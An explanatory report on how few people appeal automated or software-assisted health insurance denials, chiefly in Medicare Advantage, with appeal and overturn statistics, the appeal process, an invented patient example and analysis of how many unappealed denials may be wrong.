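# Why appeals against automated decisions reach so few of the people harmed

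## What is an automated decision, and how does a person contest one?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that someone makes by largely following what software recommends. Health insurers use such software to approve or refuse care, and welfare agencies use it to set, stop or reclaim benefits. People who lose out usually have a right to appeal. They can ask the insurer or agency to look at the case again, and often they can then take it to someone outside. Few of them appeal, so most errors may go uncorrected, which puts the value of the right in doubt.

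Much of the evidence comes from Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the government pays to provide that insurance, and more than half of the people in Medicare now belong to one. Denials and appeals in these plans can be counted because their insurers have had to report them to the government for several years, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), a brief from the health policy research group KFF.

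### How much of the decision the software makes

Software can take over all or part of a decision. Sometimes it decides alone. A benefits agency's program compares a claimant's declared income with tax records, finds a mismatch, cuts the payment and sends a letter without any official reading the file first. Sometimes the software recommends and a person signs. A program estimates that a patient with a broken hip will need 16 days in a nursing facility, and on day 16 a reviewer at the insurer ends the coverage. Sometimes the software only sorts cases. It scores each one, lets the low scores through and passes the high ones to a person, who decides.

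Sorting is often the mildest of these. Still, a claimant with a high score faces scrutiny that another with the same facts and a lower score avoids, and a reviewer who knows why a file was flagged may start out suspicious.

It is harder to tell whether a decision is automated when a doctor signs it. A doctor who refuses a request after an hour with the patient's records has made a decision, but one who signs a hundred refusals a day and never disagrees with the program has not, at least in any sense that helps the patient. The signatures look the same on paper. Telling them apart requires knowing how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they depart from the program's recommendation, and the insurer holds those records.

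A patient's denial letter is unlikely to show whether software made the decision. Federal regulations, in the January 2025 text that FindLaw reproduces, list what a Medicare Advantage insurer must put in a written denial: readable language, the specific reasons, the right to appeal and how to use it. Nothing on the list concerns software. Public statistics do not help much either, because insurers publish approval rates, denial rates and response times as single figures for all medical services. KFF found that the typical answer came within about a day and thinks that artificial intelligence and electronic systems partly explain the speed, but a quick answer does not show whether a person or software made the decision. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or deny with such technology,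 but a patient could not learn from those totals how her own request was denied. This also matters legally, because some European and US state laws give people rights that depend on whether a decision was automated.

### Refusal before care and refusal after it

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval that a doctor or hospital must obtain before giving care. If the insurer refuses, the patient usually goes without the care while the dispute runs. A claim denial is an insurer's refusal to pay for care already given, which leaves the patient facing a bill. *Internal Claims and Appeals*, from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, uses the word "claim" for both requests for authorization and requests for payment, so two statistics on denied claims may count different things.

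Insurers use prior authorization to cut unnecessary care and hold down costs. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that 99 percent of Medicare Advantage members need it for at least some services, mostly expensive ones. An insurer can also refuse only part of a request, for example by approving 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

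Stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay, are a good case to follow. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that 95 percent of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require authorization for these stays. The government's traditional Medicare program paid an average of $16,000 per stay in 2023, so the insurer has a lot of money at stake and few patients could easily cover the bill themselves.

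### One patient's appeal

Doris Kemp, an invented patient, is 79, belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan and is in hospital with a repaired hip. She cannot yet wash or climb stairs alone. Her doctor wants her to go to a skilled nursing facility, and the hospital sends the request to her plan.

The plan may review the request itself or hand it to a contractor. In June 2024 one contractor, naviHealth, processed half of all such requests at 19 insurers, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report from the US health department's inspector general. NaviHealth is a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, itself a Medicare Advantage insurer, and is known for nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long a patient will need care. A company other than Mrs. Kemp's insurer may therefore handle her case, using its own staff or software.

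If the plan refuses the request, it must send her a written notice with its reasons. Since January 2026 it must also give a specific reason to the doctor or hospital that made the request, under a rule that CMS (2024) describes in a fact sheet. She can appeal to the plan, or her doctor can appeal for her. If the doctor tells the plan that waiting could seriously endanger her life, health or recovery, the plan must answer the appeal within 72 hours instead of 30 days.

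If the plan upholds its refusal, it must send the file to an independent reviewer, a company under contract to Medicare, without Mrs. Kemp having to do anything. Since May 2026 that company has been C2C Innovative Solutions. CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* describes a gap in this protection. A plan can dismiss an appeal without ruling on it, perhaps because the paperwork naming her son as her representative is missing, and a dismissed appeal reaches the reviewer only if she or her representative asks.

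After the independent reviewer's decision, she has to start each further step herself. She can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, usually by telephone or video, then ask the Medicare Appeals Council for a review, and finally sue in federal court. The table gives the 2026 deadlines for care that a patient has not yet received. They come from Medicare's patient guide *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, the CMS rule, and CMS's flow chart *Medicare Managed Care (Part C – Medicare Advantage)*.

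| Step | Who decides | What the patient must do | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Plan or its contractor | Nothing; the doctor or hospital usually asks | 7 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| First appeal | Plan | File within 65 days of the date on the notice | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| Independent review | Outside company | Nothing; the plan sends the file | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
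| Hearing | Administrative law judge | File within 60 days; at least $200 in dispute | No statutory limit |
| Council review | Medicare Appeals Council | File within 60 days | No statutory limit |
| Lawsuit | Federal district court | File within 60 days; at least $1,960 in dispute | The court's own timetable |

The plan's first decision, its reconsideration and the independent review take at most nine days in total at the urgent pace, and up to 67 at the standard pace. Neither figure includes the time Mrs. Kemp needs to file, or the extensions of up to 14 days that the plan and the reviewer can sometimes take. While she waits, she may owe a daily share of the hospital's charges. KFF, drawing on the inspector general's work, puts the average delay after an initial refusal of this kind of care at five to six days.

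A judge will probably rule too late to get the patient into the nursing facility. If she paid for the stay herself, the judge can still get her the money back. But a patient who could not pay will have gone home without the care, and a later ruling cannot give her the weeks of therapy she missed.

### When the plan ends care already under way

Suppose instead that the plan approves the stay but decides two weeks in to stop paying. Mrs. Kemp can then ask for a fast appeal, which is a separate and much quicker process. The facility must give her a notice at least two days before coverage ends, and she must ask for the appeal by noon on the day before it ends. If the notice arrives on Monday and coverage ends on Wednesday, she has until noon on Tuesday.

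The request goes directly to a Quality Improvement Organization, another independent reviewer under contract to Medicare, instead of to the plan. According to *Fast appeals*, a second Medicare guide, the reviewer asks her why the care should continue, reads her records and decides by close of business on the day after it has the information it needs. If she loses, she may have to pay for each day she stays beyond the end date. Hospital patients get better terms. A patient who appeals by the planned day of discharge can stay until noon on the day after the decision and owes only her usual share of the cost.

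A Medicare Advantage patient who missed the noon deadline used to have to appeal to her own plan, and she lost her right to appeal if she left the facility. Both rules changed in January 2025, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people. The independent reviewer now takes late requests too, and a patient can still appeal after she leaves. But Medicare's own guide still has the old advice to go to the plan, so a patient who misses the deadline and follows that advice may send her appeal to the wrong place.

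A patient who wins an appeal may have to appeal again, because the plan can issue a new termination notice within days. Lipschutz, in *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans*, describes a real patient, Mrs. S, aged 82, who had multiple sclerosis and a broken leg. Her doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks in a nursing facility, but the first termination notice came after seven days. She appealed that notice and five more over the next six weeks, which took an estimated 20 hours a week, and left the facility after the last denial. Her pressure wounds worsened, and surgeons amputated her leg.

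Lipschutz writes for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients, and chose a case with a terrible outcome to make an argument. One case cannot show how often this happens, or that a longer stay would have saved the leg. But LeadingAge also reports repeated appeals, and says its members have seen patients appeal as many as nine times. Since 2025, a plan that lost the previous appeal must state what has changed in the patient's condition, but the patient receives this detailed explanation only after appealing again.

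### Plans in which the patient must start the outside review

Medicare Advantage is the only one of the main kinds of private or privately run coverage that automatically sends rejected appeals to an independent reviewer. People who buy their own insurance on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces have longer to appeal, at least 180 days. The insurer must answer within 30 days for care not yet received or 60 days for care already given, as KFF's *I was denied coverage for a health service/prescription drug* (2025) explains. If the insurer refuses again, the case ends unless the patient asks for an external review. Under the federal process, the patient has four months to ask and the reviewer has up to 45 days to decide, according to CMS's *HHS-Administered Federal External Review Process for Health Insurance Coverage*.

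Workers with insurance through an employer must likewise ask for outside review themselves. The procedure can vary by employer, and the Department of Labor directs workers to their plan's Summary Plan Description to find it. Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes, mostly runs through private plans as well. A Medicaid patient whose plan upholds a refusal can ask the state for a hearing, but no medical reviewer outside the plan sees the case automatically.

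This difference may affect what insurers do before a case reaches outside review. When an independent reviewer overrules a Medicare Advantage plan, that counts against the plan's public quality rating, so a plan that expects to lose has a reason to reverse its denial at the first appeal. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review makes plans examine first appeals more carefully. Where patients must request outside review themselves, the insurer can reasonably expect that many will not.

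### Recourse, contestability and the three rates

Recourse is any route by which an affected person can get a decision changed, such as an appeal, a complaint, a tribunal or a court. Mrs. Kemp has many such routes. Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, as distinct from the formal right to do so. A patient whose daughter is a nurse and whose doctor will call the health plan that afternoon can contest a decision more easily than a patient who lives alone and cannot follow the notice, even though both have the same recourse.

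Three rates describe what appeals achieve. Imagine an insurer that issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 100 of them, and 80 of those appeals end in a full or partial reversal. The appeal rate is appeals divided by denials, here 10 percent. The overturn rate is reversals divided by appeals decided, here 80 percent. Multiplying the two gives the share of denials reversed, the fraction of all denials that appeals undo:

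0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

The overturn rate excludes withdrawn and dismissed appeals, so the multiplication is exact only if every appeal receives a decision. The invented proportions are close to those KFF reports for Medicare Advantage in 2024.

The overturn rate gets the most attention, but it can mislead on its own. Suppose a second insurer also issues 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 400 and win 160. Its overturn rate is 40 percent, half the first insurer's, but appeals undo 16 percent of its denials, twice the first insurer's share.

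The overturn rate also doesn't measure how many errors remain. At the first insurer, 900 denials were never reviewed. Assuming all 80 reversals corrected real errors, appeals left 120 errors in place if 200 of the original 1,000 denials were wrong, and 620 if 700 were wrong. The insurer would report an 80 percent overturn rate in both cases.

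## How many denials are appealed, and how many are reversed?

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7 percent, in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded in full or in part, according to KFF. About 470,000 denials were therefore appealed and 380,000 reversed, which is 9.3 percent of all denials, while the other 3.7 million stood.

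Patients and doctors appealed 7.5 percent of denials in 2019 and 11.7 percent in 2023, after which the rate leveled off. Insurers reversed more than eight in ten appealed denials in each of these years, so appeals now overturn a larger share of all denials mainly because more denials are appealed. But of the roughly 3.2 million denials in 2023, about 2.8 million were never appealed, and that number rose to 3.6 million in 2024 because total denials grew while the appeal rate stayed flat.

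The rates vary widely between insurers. CVS members appealed 19.9 percent of denials, the highest rate among the large companies, and Centene reversed 95.5 percent of the denials its members appealed. Kaiser members appealed 1.6 percent of denials and won 51 percent of those appeals, so appeals reversed less than 1 percent of Kaiser's denials. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, and some disagreements there may end before anyone files an appeal.

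An insurer's denial rate is a poor guide to how many denials its members receive, because the number of requests per member also varies. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests, more than twice Humana's 5.8 percent, but it handled 1.0 request per member to Humana's 2.2. Each company therefore issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

Traditional Medicare requires authorization for only a few services, such as some outpatient procedures, medical equipment and non-emergency ambulance trips. In fiscal year 2022, the latest with comparable appeal figures, it refused 72,029 requests. Patients and providers appealed 6.4 percent of those refusals and won 28.7 percent of the appeals, so appeals reversed under 2 percent of the refusals.

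### Marketplace plans, where most appeals fail

The longest-running figures for plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, cover claims for care already given. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts 451 million claims from in-network providers, the doctors and hospitals under contract with the insurer. Insurers denied about 85 million of them, or 19 percent. Members appealed at least 262,982 denials, or about 0.3 percent.

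Insurers upheld 165,863 of the appealed denials. KFF puts that at 66 percent of appeals, though dividing it by the published number of appeals gives 63 percent. With either figure, insurers reversed about one in a thousand of all denials on appeal.

Most appeals in these plans therefore fail. The often repeated finding that insurers reverse denials when patients appeal is true of Medicare Advantage, but not of American health insurance in general.

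The 0.3 percent appeal rate also has to be interpreted carefully, because many denied claims give a patient nothing to contest. Administrative problems, such as duplicate bills, missing information and late filing, account for 25 percent of the reasons insurers gave for in-network denials, while the largest category, "other," accounts for 36 percent. Services the plan excludes account for 13 percent, missing authorizations or referrals for 9 percent, and lack of medical necessity for only 5 percent.

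As a rough calculation, suppose that 5 percent of the 85 million denials were made on medical grounds, and that every appeal concerned one of them. The appeal rate for those denials would then be about 6 percent, which is twenty times the published rate but still only about half the rate in Medicare Advantage.

In 2024, members requested at least 5,881 appeals to outside reviewers, about 4 percent of the denials that insurers had upheld and roughly one for every 14,000 original denials. KFF could not calculate how often the reviewers overruled insurers because the government withholds counts below ten. However, it cites research on four states that publish these decisions, where outside reviewers overturned almost half of the denials they examined.

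Figures are even scarcer for employer plans, which cover most Americans under 65. Federal law requires these plans to disclose their denials, but the government has not put the requirement into effect.

### Medicaid, and why the 2025 figures look different

Medicaid plans refused more than 2 million authorization requests in 2019, nearly 13 percent of the total, according to a federal report that KFF cites. Insurers in several government-regulated programs had to post newer figures on their websites by March 2026, and KFF collected them from the largest insurers. In 2025, those insurers' Medicaid plans refused 14 percent of standard (non-urgent) requests and reversed 47 percent of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed. Their Marketplace plans refused 18 percent and reversed 43 percent of appealed refusals.

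The disclosure rule does not require insurers to publish how many people appealed, so the share of Medicaid denials reversed is unknown. If Medicaid patients appealed as often as Medicare Advantage members did in 2024, about 5 percent of their denials would be reversed.

The same company can reverse appealed denials at very different rates in different programs. Centene reversed more than 90 percent in Medicare Advantage but 54 percent in its Marketplace plans. That fits the inspector general's suggestion that automatic outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers more willing to reverse themselves. UnitedHealth's record fits less well, because it reversed 81 percent in its Medicaid plans, which have no such automatic review. Patients and services also differ between programs, and the disclosures do not separate the effects of those differences from the effect of outside review.

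In the 2025 disclosures, Medicare Advantage insurers seem to deny more often (12 percent instead of 7.7) and to have a smaller share of appealed denials overturned (67 percent instead of 80.7). Much of this difference may come from how the figures were compiled.

The 2024 denial rate pools all requests to all insurers. For 2025, KFF had percentages from six large insurers, which cover 69 percent of members, and weighted them by membership. This gives a company that receives few requests and denies a large share of them more influence than pooling would. If UnitedHealth and Humana had equal membership, for example, their 2024 denial rates would average 9.3 percent when weighted by members and 8.0 percent when weighted by requests.

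The 12 percent also covers only standard requests, but that explains little of the difference from 7.7 percent. Insurers refused 10 percent of urgent requests, so the combined rate must be between 10 and 12 percent. UnitedHealth's rate went from 12.8 percent of all requests in 2024 to 17 percent of standard requests in 2025. Weighting between companies cannot explain a change within one company, so some of the increase may well be real.

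The two overturn rates cover different appeals. The 2024 rate covers only the insurer's own reconsideration. For 2025, CMS told insurers to combine all levels of appeal, including outside review, so later rulings in the insurer's favor can lower the rate. CMS seems to have added that instruction only in early 2026, and some insurers may not have followed it. The 2025 rate also leaves out urgent appeals. In addition, insurers are weighted by membership, so Kaiser, which reversed only 40 percent, counts in proportion to its membership even though its members had filed very few appeals the year before. The fall from 80.7 to 67 percent is therefore weak evidence that appeals have become harder to win.

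### Care after a hospital stay

Mrs. Kemp is waiting in hospital for a place in a nursing facility. Two studies published in June 2026 by HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, are closer to her situation than an average across all services. They cover requests made in June 2024 to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, which together have 86 percent of all Medicare Advantage members.

One is the skilled nursing study, which found that half of the requests went through naviHealth. The other, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two kinds of care that are more expensive. Long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions, such as patients who need help breathing, for more than 25 days on average. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy after events such as strokes. In 2023,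 traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a long-term care hospital stay and $24,000 for an inpatient rehabilitation stay.

The table uses the rates as KFF reports them, with the share of denials reversed worked out from the appeal and overturn rates.

| Care requested | Denial rate | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Share of denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
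| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| All services, full year 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |

The 95 percent reversal rate for appealed skilled nursing denials attracted most of the attention. But appeals reversed only a slightly larger share of all skilled nursing denials than of the other two kinds, because patients appealed denials of long-term hospital care twice as often. More than four in five denials of each kind stood.

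These percentages cover a fairly small number of people in a single month. Dehoff (2026), in *OIG Report Highlights Concerns With IRF Denials, Overturns by Medicare Advantage Plans*, gives about 3,200 requests for long-term care hospitals and 19,400 for rehabilitation. Insurers denied 65 percent of the long-term hospital requests, or about 2,100, and appeals reversed about 270 of those denials. Dehoff puts the average denial rate for rehabilitation at 43 percent, not 54, possibly because that average counts every insurer equally and the largest insurers denied a larger share of requests. This difference does not affect the share of denials reversed.

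Refusal and reversal rates varied widely between insurers. Rehabilitation patients who appealed won 14 percent of the time at one company and 86 percent at another. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, refused 66 percent of rehabilitation requests, compared with an average of 41 percent at 16 smaller insurers, according to a letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of the skilled nursing refusals that patients or providers appealed.

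Insurers' denial rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4 percent to 23 percent. HHS OIG found that insurers refused 40 percent of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11 percent of other members' requests. According to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, some insurers refused because they thought these residents could return to their nursing home and get occasional nursing or therapy there, and others because they doubted that people with severe conditions could take part in daily therapy.

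Insurers dispute what the overturn rates mean. AHIP, their trade association, points out that a provider may supply documents on appeal that were missing from the first request, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. The published rates do not separate those cases from ones in which the insurer misjudged a complete file.

Nobody can yet track these rates from year to year, because insurers do not routinely report denials and appeals by type of care. HHS OIG has asked CMS to collect data on individual requests, including the service and any contractor involved, and lists the recommendation as unimplemented. CMS has started piloting more detailed reporting and expects to require it in 2027, but KFF thinks the results are several years away.

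These studies leave out the fast appeals that patients file when an insurer ends a nursing stay early. Acentra Health, the independent reviewer for 29 states, examined such appeals from May 2024 to April 2025. Medicare Advantage members filed 93 percent of the nursing facility appeals it received, although they made up only 51.6 percent of people with Medicare in those states. When patients appealed again during the same stay, Acentra's reviewers disagreed with the plan 77 percent of the time. Lipschutz, who reports these findings, does not give the number of termination notices that nobody appealed, so readers cannot use the findings to calculate the appeal rate or the share of denials reversed.

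### Why surveys find so many more appeals

Appeals appear much more common in surveys of patients than in insurers' records. In a 2023 KFF survey, one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year said they had filed a formal appeal. That is about thirty times the appeal rate for HealthCare.gov claims. A survey that asks whether people challenged a denial in any way can easily produce a figure near one half. These figures could all be accurate because they measure different things.

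Survey figures are based on people, while insurers' figures are based on claims, and one hospital visit can produce many claims. Someone who appeals one of twenty denials counts as an appellant in a survey but adds only one appeal to the insurer's twenty denials. The 85 million denials on HealthCare.gov come to very roughly six per member in a year.

People also remember only some of their denials. In a January 2026 KFF poll, a third of insured adults said that in the previous two years an insurer had refused to cover something their doctor prescribed. If patients noticed every denial, that share would be hard to reconcile with six denials per member a year on HealthCare.gov, though the comparison is loose because the poll covered all kinds of insurance. A patient may never notice that an insurer rejected a duplicate bill. People probably remember the expensive or frightening denials, which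 they have most reason to fight.

Patients and insurers may differ on what counts as an appeal. A patient who phones the insurer, complains and gets the bill paid may reasonably tell an interviewer that she challenged the denial, while the insurer may record only a phone call.

Corrected bills complicate the count further. Suppose an insurer rejects a claim because the doctor's office misspelled the patient's name. If the office corrects and resubmits the claim and the insurer pays, the claim no longer counts as denied. The patient may remember a successful challenge, but the published data contain neither a denial nor an appeal. If the office sends a new claim instead, the original stays in the data as a denial that nobody appealed, even though the insurer has paid for the care.

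An invented example shows how much the rates can differ. A hundred patients have 3,000 denied claims among them, mostly for paperwork problems they never hear about. Each patient remembers one denial. Fifty challenge it, usually by calling the insurer or the doctor's office, and ten of those file a formal appeal. Fifty percent of the patients have therefore challenged a denial and 10 percent have formally appealed, but the appeal rate in the insurer's records is 0.3 percent (10 of 3,000 denied claims).

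The most useful rate would be appeals per denial that deprived someone of care or money, but neither claims data nor surveys provide it. Claims data include denials that harmed nobody, and surveys miss harmful denials that people forgot or never understood. The Medicare Advantage rate of 11.5 percent probably comes closest, because each denial concerns care that a doctor or other provider requested.

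### How many of these denials involved automation?

Nobody outside the insurers knows how many of these denials involved automation, and some insurers may not know either. The appeal data do not record whether software made or recommended a decision, so nobody can use them to compare how often patients appeal automated and human denials, or how often they win.

The best evidence on insurers' use of AI comes from a survey that 16 state regulators sent in October 2024. In *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues report answers from 93 companies, 84 percent of which used AI somewhere in their health insurance business. Of the 76 that sold individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 of those used it regularly. Only nine were using, planning or exploring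 it to review requests for denial, and four of those used it regularly.

The pattern was similar in other kinds of coverage. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) counts 47 insurers of small employers with an actual or possible use for approvals and seven with one for denials. Among insurers of large employers, the numbers were 45 and five.

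Summaries of the survey tend to make AI use sound more established than it was. The report's own summary says that 12 percent of companies use AI to deny authorizations, but this is the nine companies out of 76, and five of those nine were still doing research. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making* cites the survey as finding that 37 percent of large insurers used AI for prior authorization. That matches the survey's company-wide table only if one counts the 16 insurers that expected to start within a year along with the 18 already using it, out of 93. The 18 alone would be 19 percent. The survey's answers are also not fully consistent, because 29 companies reported regular use in individual policies.

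Software can contribute to denials that a person issues, so the low figures for denial do not show that it plays little part. One insurer described a model that approves some requests automatically and passes the rest to a person, so it affects who can be refused without refusing anyone itself. Other companies use AI to pick out relevant passages from medical records, and a reviewer who relies on those passages may miss something elsewhere in the file.

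The survey's definition of AI also leaves out much ordinary automation. It includes some fairly simple statistical models but excludes scorecards that apply fixed rules. An insurer whose program automatically rejects every request lacking a certain billing code could therefore truthfully answer that it uses no AI to deny care.

The survey did not cover Medicare Advantage, which has the best appeal data. The program's largest insurers told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that human reviewers had to make all final denials, but the subcommittee documented ways employees may have felt pressure to follow the software's recommendations. LeadingAge says naviHealth uses an algorithm for initial nursing facility requests too, but the published figures do not show how often its reviewers depart from the result.

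The survey answers are also nearly two years old, and both insurers and the government have since expanded their use of AI. In January 2026 CMS began testing AI for prior authorization of selected services in traditional Medicare in six states, though KFF found little public information about the technology. Washington State may provide some better data. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision*, a law in force there since June 2026 restricts the use of AI in denials and requires insurers to report prior authorization figures to the state's insurance commissioner.

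## How many of the denials that nobody appeals are wrong?

In 2024, nobody appealed about 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials. If the 80.7 percent overturn rate for appealed denials applied to them too, about 2.9 million would have been wrong. A government audit of a random sample of denials from 2019 points to a much lower number, perhaps 400,000. The estimates differ so much because the overturn rate covers only denials that someone chose to appeal, and because insurers sometimes have reasons to reverse a correct denial.

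### Why appealed denials may differ from the rest

Patients and doctors probably choose which denials to appeal partly on the strength of the case. A doctor who is sure that a patient qualifies for a nursing facility is more likely to spend an afternoon on an appeal than one who thought the request was unlikely to be approved. If most people choose this way, the overturn rate on appeals overstates the share of unappealed denials that were wrong.

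But some strong cases may go unappealed because the patient is too ill to pursue them. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver points out that older people in cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. Such patients may also need skilled care more than most.

KFF's figures offer a little evidence. The appeal rate rose by more than half between 2019 and 2023, but the overturn rate stayed above 80 percent. If people had appealed only their best cases in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker and lowered the overturn rate. So at least some of the denials that people didn't appeal in 2019 were probably as winnable as the ones they did. We can infer little from this about the 88 percent of denials that still went unappealed in 2023, and the mix of denials may have changed over those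 years.

### How wide the range is

For every 100 skilled nursing denials in June 2024, patients or providers appealed 18, and insurers reversed about 17 of those and upheld one. Nobody tested whether the other 82 were right. If we assume for now that every reversal corrected an error and that the upheld denial was right, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17 percent, if all 82 were right, to 99 percent, if all 82 were wrong.

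The same reasoning works for any kind of care. Call the appeal rate *a*, the overturn rate *v*, and the share of unappealed denials that were wrong *u*. Then

share of all denials that were wrong = *a* × *v* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

Insurers' records show the share of denials that are appealed (*a*) and the share of those appeals that succeed (*v*), but not the share of unappealed denials that are wrong (*u*), which could be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest and highest possible values for the share of all denials that are wrong therefore differ by 1 − *a*, the share that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both values but doesn't narrow the range.

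| Care requested | If every unappealed denial was right | If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones | If every unappealed denial was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 17% | 95% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 13% | 43% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 13% | 36% | 77% |
| All services, full year 2024 | 9% | 81% | 98% |

The range narrows if we assume that unappealed denials were no more likely to be wrong than appealed ones, because the third column then becomes the upper limit. For long-term care hospitals, the range shrinks considerably, from 13–77 percent to 13–36 percent, but for skilled nursing it only shrinks from 17–99 percent to 17–95 percent. The opposite assumption, that unappealed denials were at least as likely to be wrong, gives 36–77 percent for long-term care hospitals and 95–99 percent for skilled nursing. One reason to doubt the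 first assumption is that patients in cognitive decline may not appeal even when a denial is wrong. The second is doubtful because doctors may choose their strongest cases to appeal.

HHS OIG concluded from the 95 percent overturn rate that "some" patients had initially been refused necessary care. It called the unappealed denials a concern but did not estimate how many were wrong.

### Does a reversal prove an error?

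The ranges above depend on the premise that insurers reverse only denials that were wrong. AHIP, the insurers' association, disputes this, citing documents that arrive only on appeal.

AHIP's objection depends on what counts as an error. If the office forgets to send Mrs. Kemp's therapy notes and the plan refuses her request, the plan may have judged the file correctly even though she qualified for the care. AHIP's explanation would clear the plan of misreading the file, but a patient in the same position who never appeals would still go without care that Medicare covers.

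New documents in an appeal also don't prove that the original request lacked enough evidence. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the audit of denials from 2019, describes an 81-year-old with cancer of the lining of the uterus whose insurer refused a CT scan. Her doctor sent more information, appealed and won, five weeks after the original request. The auditors' physicians found that the first request already had enough information to justify the scan.

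Insurers may also concede appeals they could have defended. KFF suggests that those expecting few appeals may concede them to protect their quality ratings from a loss at independent review. UnitedHealth's record would fit such a policy. Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, gives the counts behind the skilled nursing percentages as 2,445 appeals and 2,313 reversals. UnitedHealth received 42 percent of those appeals and reversed 99.7 percent of them. But the other insurers together reversed about 91 percent, so one company's policy cannot explain the high rate.

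Insurers do not concede every appeal. They reversed only 36 percent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. A stay there costs far more than one in a nursing facility, so an insurer may decide that defending the denial is worth the risk to its rating. More of the expensive requests may also have been unjustified. In the statement that Becker's reports, AHIP cites a 2018 HHS OIG estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary.

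If insurers do concede easily, many skilled nursing patients could have won an appeal even against a correct denial. In *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, an article for the American Medical Association (AMA), Henry argues that many patients missed necessary treatment they would probably have received by appealing. That may be true if only one more patient appeals, but if everyone did, conceding would cost insurers several times as much, and they might well defend more denials.

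Denials upheld on appeal can also be wrong. CVS reversed 10 percent of the long-term hospital denials that patients appealed, while another insurer, Elevance, reversed 69 percent. This gap could mean that CVS's denials were far more accurate, but CVS refused 80 percent of requests for this care, the highest rate reported among the big insurers. It seems at least as likely that the two insurers judge appeals by different standards. Research on external review in four states found that outside reviewers overturned almost half of the upheld denials they examined.

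Unless we assume that appeals are decided correctly, the appeals data are consistent with any error rate from 0 to 100 percent. Yaver proposes that insurers explain each reversal. The explanations would show whether a denial was wrong from the start or was reversed because of a billing mistake or a change in the patient's condition, but they would cover only the denials that someone appealed.

### An audit that did not depend on appeals

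For the 2022 audit, HHS OIG drew its own sample of denials, regardless of whether anyone had appealed them. It chose 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which together covered nearly 80 percent of all members, and obtained a list of every denial they issued from June 1 to 7, 2019. It randomly selected 250 denied authorizations and 250 denied payments. After it removed cases that were not real coverage decisions, such as duplicate bills, 247 authorizations and 183 payments remained.

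Experts in medical coding and billing compared each case with Medicare's rules and the insurer's own. In 162 cases a physician also judged whether the patient needed the care. The denial counted as correct if that physician thought the care unnecessary, but if the physician thought it necessary, a panel of three had to agree before the denial could count as wrongful. Doubtful cases therefore tended to go in the insurer's favor.

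The table gives HHS OIG's estimates, with 95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses. Payment requests also had to meet the insurer's billing rules.

| | Refused authorizations | Refused payments |
|---|---|---|
| Request met the rules | 13.3% (8.9–19.3) | 18.1% (11.7–26.8) |
| Request met the rules and the insurer reversed the denial within three months | 2.8% (1.4–5.7) | 6.3% (3.0–12.9) |

The sample contained 30 refused authorizations that met Medicare's rules. In 17 of them, the insurer had applied clinical criteria that are not in those rules. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. HHS OIG found that traditional Medicare would probably have covered the care, but it could not determine whether all of these denials were improper because Medicare's guidance at the time did not make clear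 which extra criteria insurers could use.

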